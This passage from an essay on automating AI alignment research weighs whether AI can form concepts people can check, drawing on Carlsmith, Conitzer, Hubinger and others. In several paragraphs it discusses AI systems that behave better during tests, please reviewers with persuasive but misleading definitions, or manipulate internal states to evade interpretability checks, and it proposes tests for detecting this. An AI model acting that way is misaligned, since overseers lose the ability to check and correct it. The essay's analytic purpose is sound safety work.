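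Cotton-Barratt writes that anyone who automated conceptual alignment research well "should be approximately done", because the AI could prepare the rest of the work. Conitzer is less optimistic. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", since making the AI that does it would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. Carlsmith's reviewers weaken this objection, because people who can check the concepts can still correct the AI after they have built it. The objection applies fully only if people can't check the concepts.

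Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that could give an early sign. Researchers would collect the notes, code and meeting records of finished projects newer than a model's training data, give an agent the records up to some date, and let it continue the work. The best projects here would be ones in which the team later had to change its question, as the deception benchmark's team did when it had to separate lying from being wrong. If agents often made the same change, or a different one that experts thought as good, it would be reasonable to expect checkable concepts from AI. It would matter just as much whether agents also proposed changes on projects where the original question was fine.

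### If AI forms concepts that people cannot check

Conitzer compares people who supervise a far more capable AI to a dog whose owner asks whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful input on whether to have dinner or go to the park first. It cannot help choose a country, and even after the move it will have little idea what happened.

The comparison may overstate the difficulty. People can read, ask questions and take years over an answer, as mathematicians are starting to do with the Riemann proof. But a computer had already verified that proof, and no comparable check is possible for a definition of corrigibility. If people cannot follow the argument for the definition, they have to rely on the AI's word and whatever they know about the AI.

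A plan that relies on AI labour would then depend almost entirely on the third step of Carlsmith's proposal, in which people would trust the AI's concepts because it had been skilful and honest on everything they could check. Such trust is not absurd, since patients trust surgeons on the same basis, but patients can also find out how earlier operations went.

The risk of error also accumulates if each generation of AI assesses the next. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. To reach 95% for all ten, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable, and nobody can measure reliability that precisely on questions they can't check.

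People in this situation might not realize it. An AI trained to please reviewers would produce definitions that seem clear and persuasive, and reviewers who misunderstood a definition would feel as confident as those who understood it. Researchers could test for this by having an AI explain its concept to a group of people, then asking both the AI and the people to apply it to several hundred new cases. If only the AI's answers predicted later behaviour, the concept would be real but beyond the people's understanding, and if neither set of answers did, the concept would be empty.

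Bowkis and colleagues suggest another useful exercise, in which one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to help find them. The exercise could be repeated with each generation of models. If the finders caught a smaller share of the errors each time but stayed just as confident, people would be losing the ability to check research, and it would be time to stop relying on human approval.

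Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, offers some hope in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He expects that judging models by their behaviour will get harder as they improve, because a more capable model can act better during tests. He sees no similar reason for reading their internal states to get harder, since a more capable model isn't clearly better at not thinking about what it is doing. Carlsmith is less sure, at least about superintelligences, which might be able to manipulate their internal states. People could use a tool that detects hidden plans to learn that an AI is honest, which would be very valuable, but an honest AI can still have a bad concept.

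### If AI forms few concepts and people remain the bottleneck

AI might also keep finding known facts, writing code and proving what people ask it to prove, as the researchers in agent foundations describe. Alignment research would still go faster, but the share of time that people spend on formulation would limit the speedup.

The danger is that research on AI capabilities would not have the same limit. Suppose a new generation of AI used to take 12 months to build, and its alignment research took 6 months of formulation and 6 months of experiments. If AI makes everything except formulation ten times faster, the next generation arrives after 1.2 months, but its alignment research takes 6.6 months. The example exaggerates the problem if most generations need no new concepts, or if capabilities research also depends on ideas that AI can't supply. However, a reader of Carlsmith's essay gave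 a reason to expect some gap. Developers can eventually judge capabilities by plain measures such as revenue, and they can usually try again after a failure. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be easier to automate.

Under these conditions, a plan that relies on AI labour would also have to rely on people. David Africa, an alignment researcher, argues that researchers with good taste and a sense of direction become more valuable as the cost of carrying out research falls. He wants funders to invest heavily in them and stop paying for the capacity to carry out projects.

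Hubinger supports using automated researchers, but gives several reasons why people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves. They may need to solve some of those problems just to make the automated researcher safe, and there may be too little time to leave them all to the end. He also writes that "We need to know what we're automating", because people who have never worked on a problem cannot tell whether an AI is making progress on it. This last argument is a good one even for those who expect AI to form concepts well, because people reviewing the AI's work would need the same experience.

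If AI forms few concepts, people would also need more time to form them, and slowing the development of capabilities would be the only way to keep alignment research from falling behind. Carlsmith thinks that slowing down remains extremely important even if the automation of alignment research succeeds.

The sign would be a growing gap in published research between how quickly agents reach high scores on new safety benchmarks, often within days, and how rarely they come up with the benchmarks or the distinctions behind them. Somebody could start tracking this now by recording who first proposed the failure that each new alignment benchmark measures. This would need care, because researchers may not mention that an AI gave them the idea, or may credit an AI with an idea that their own question contained. The pattern could also change quickly. Africa advises the field to watch for sudden jumps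 in AI's ability to reason or to verify work, which could make it possible to automate turning vague ideas into exact definitions.
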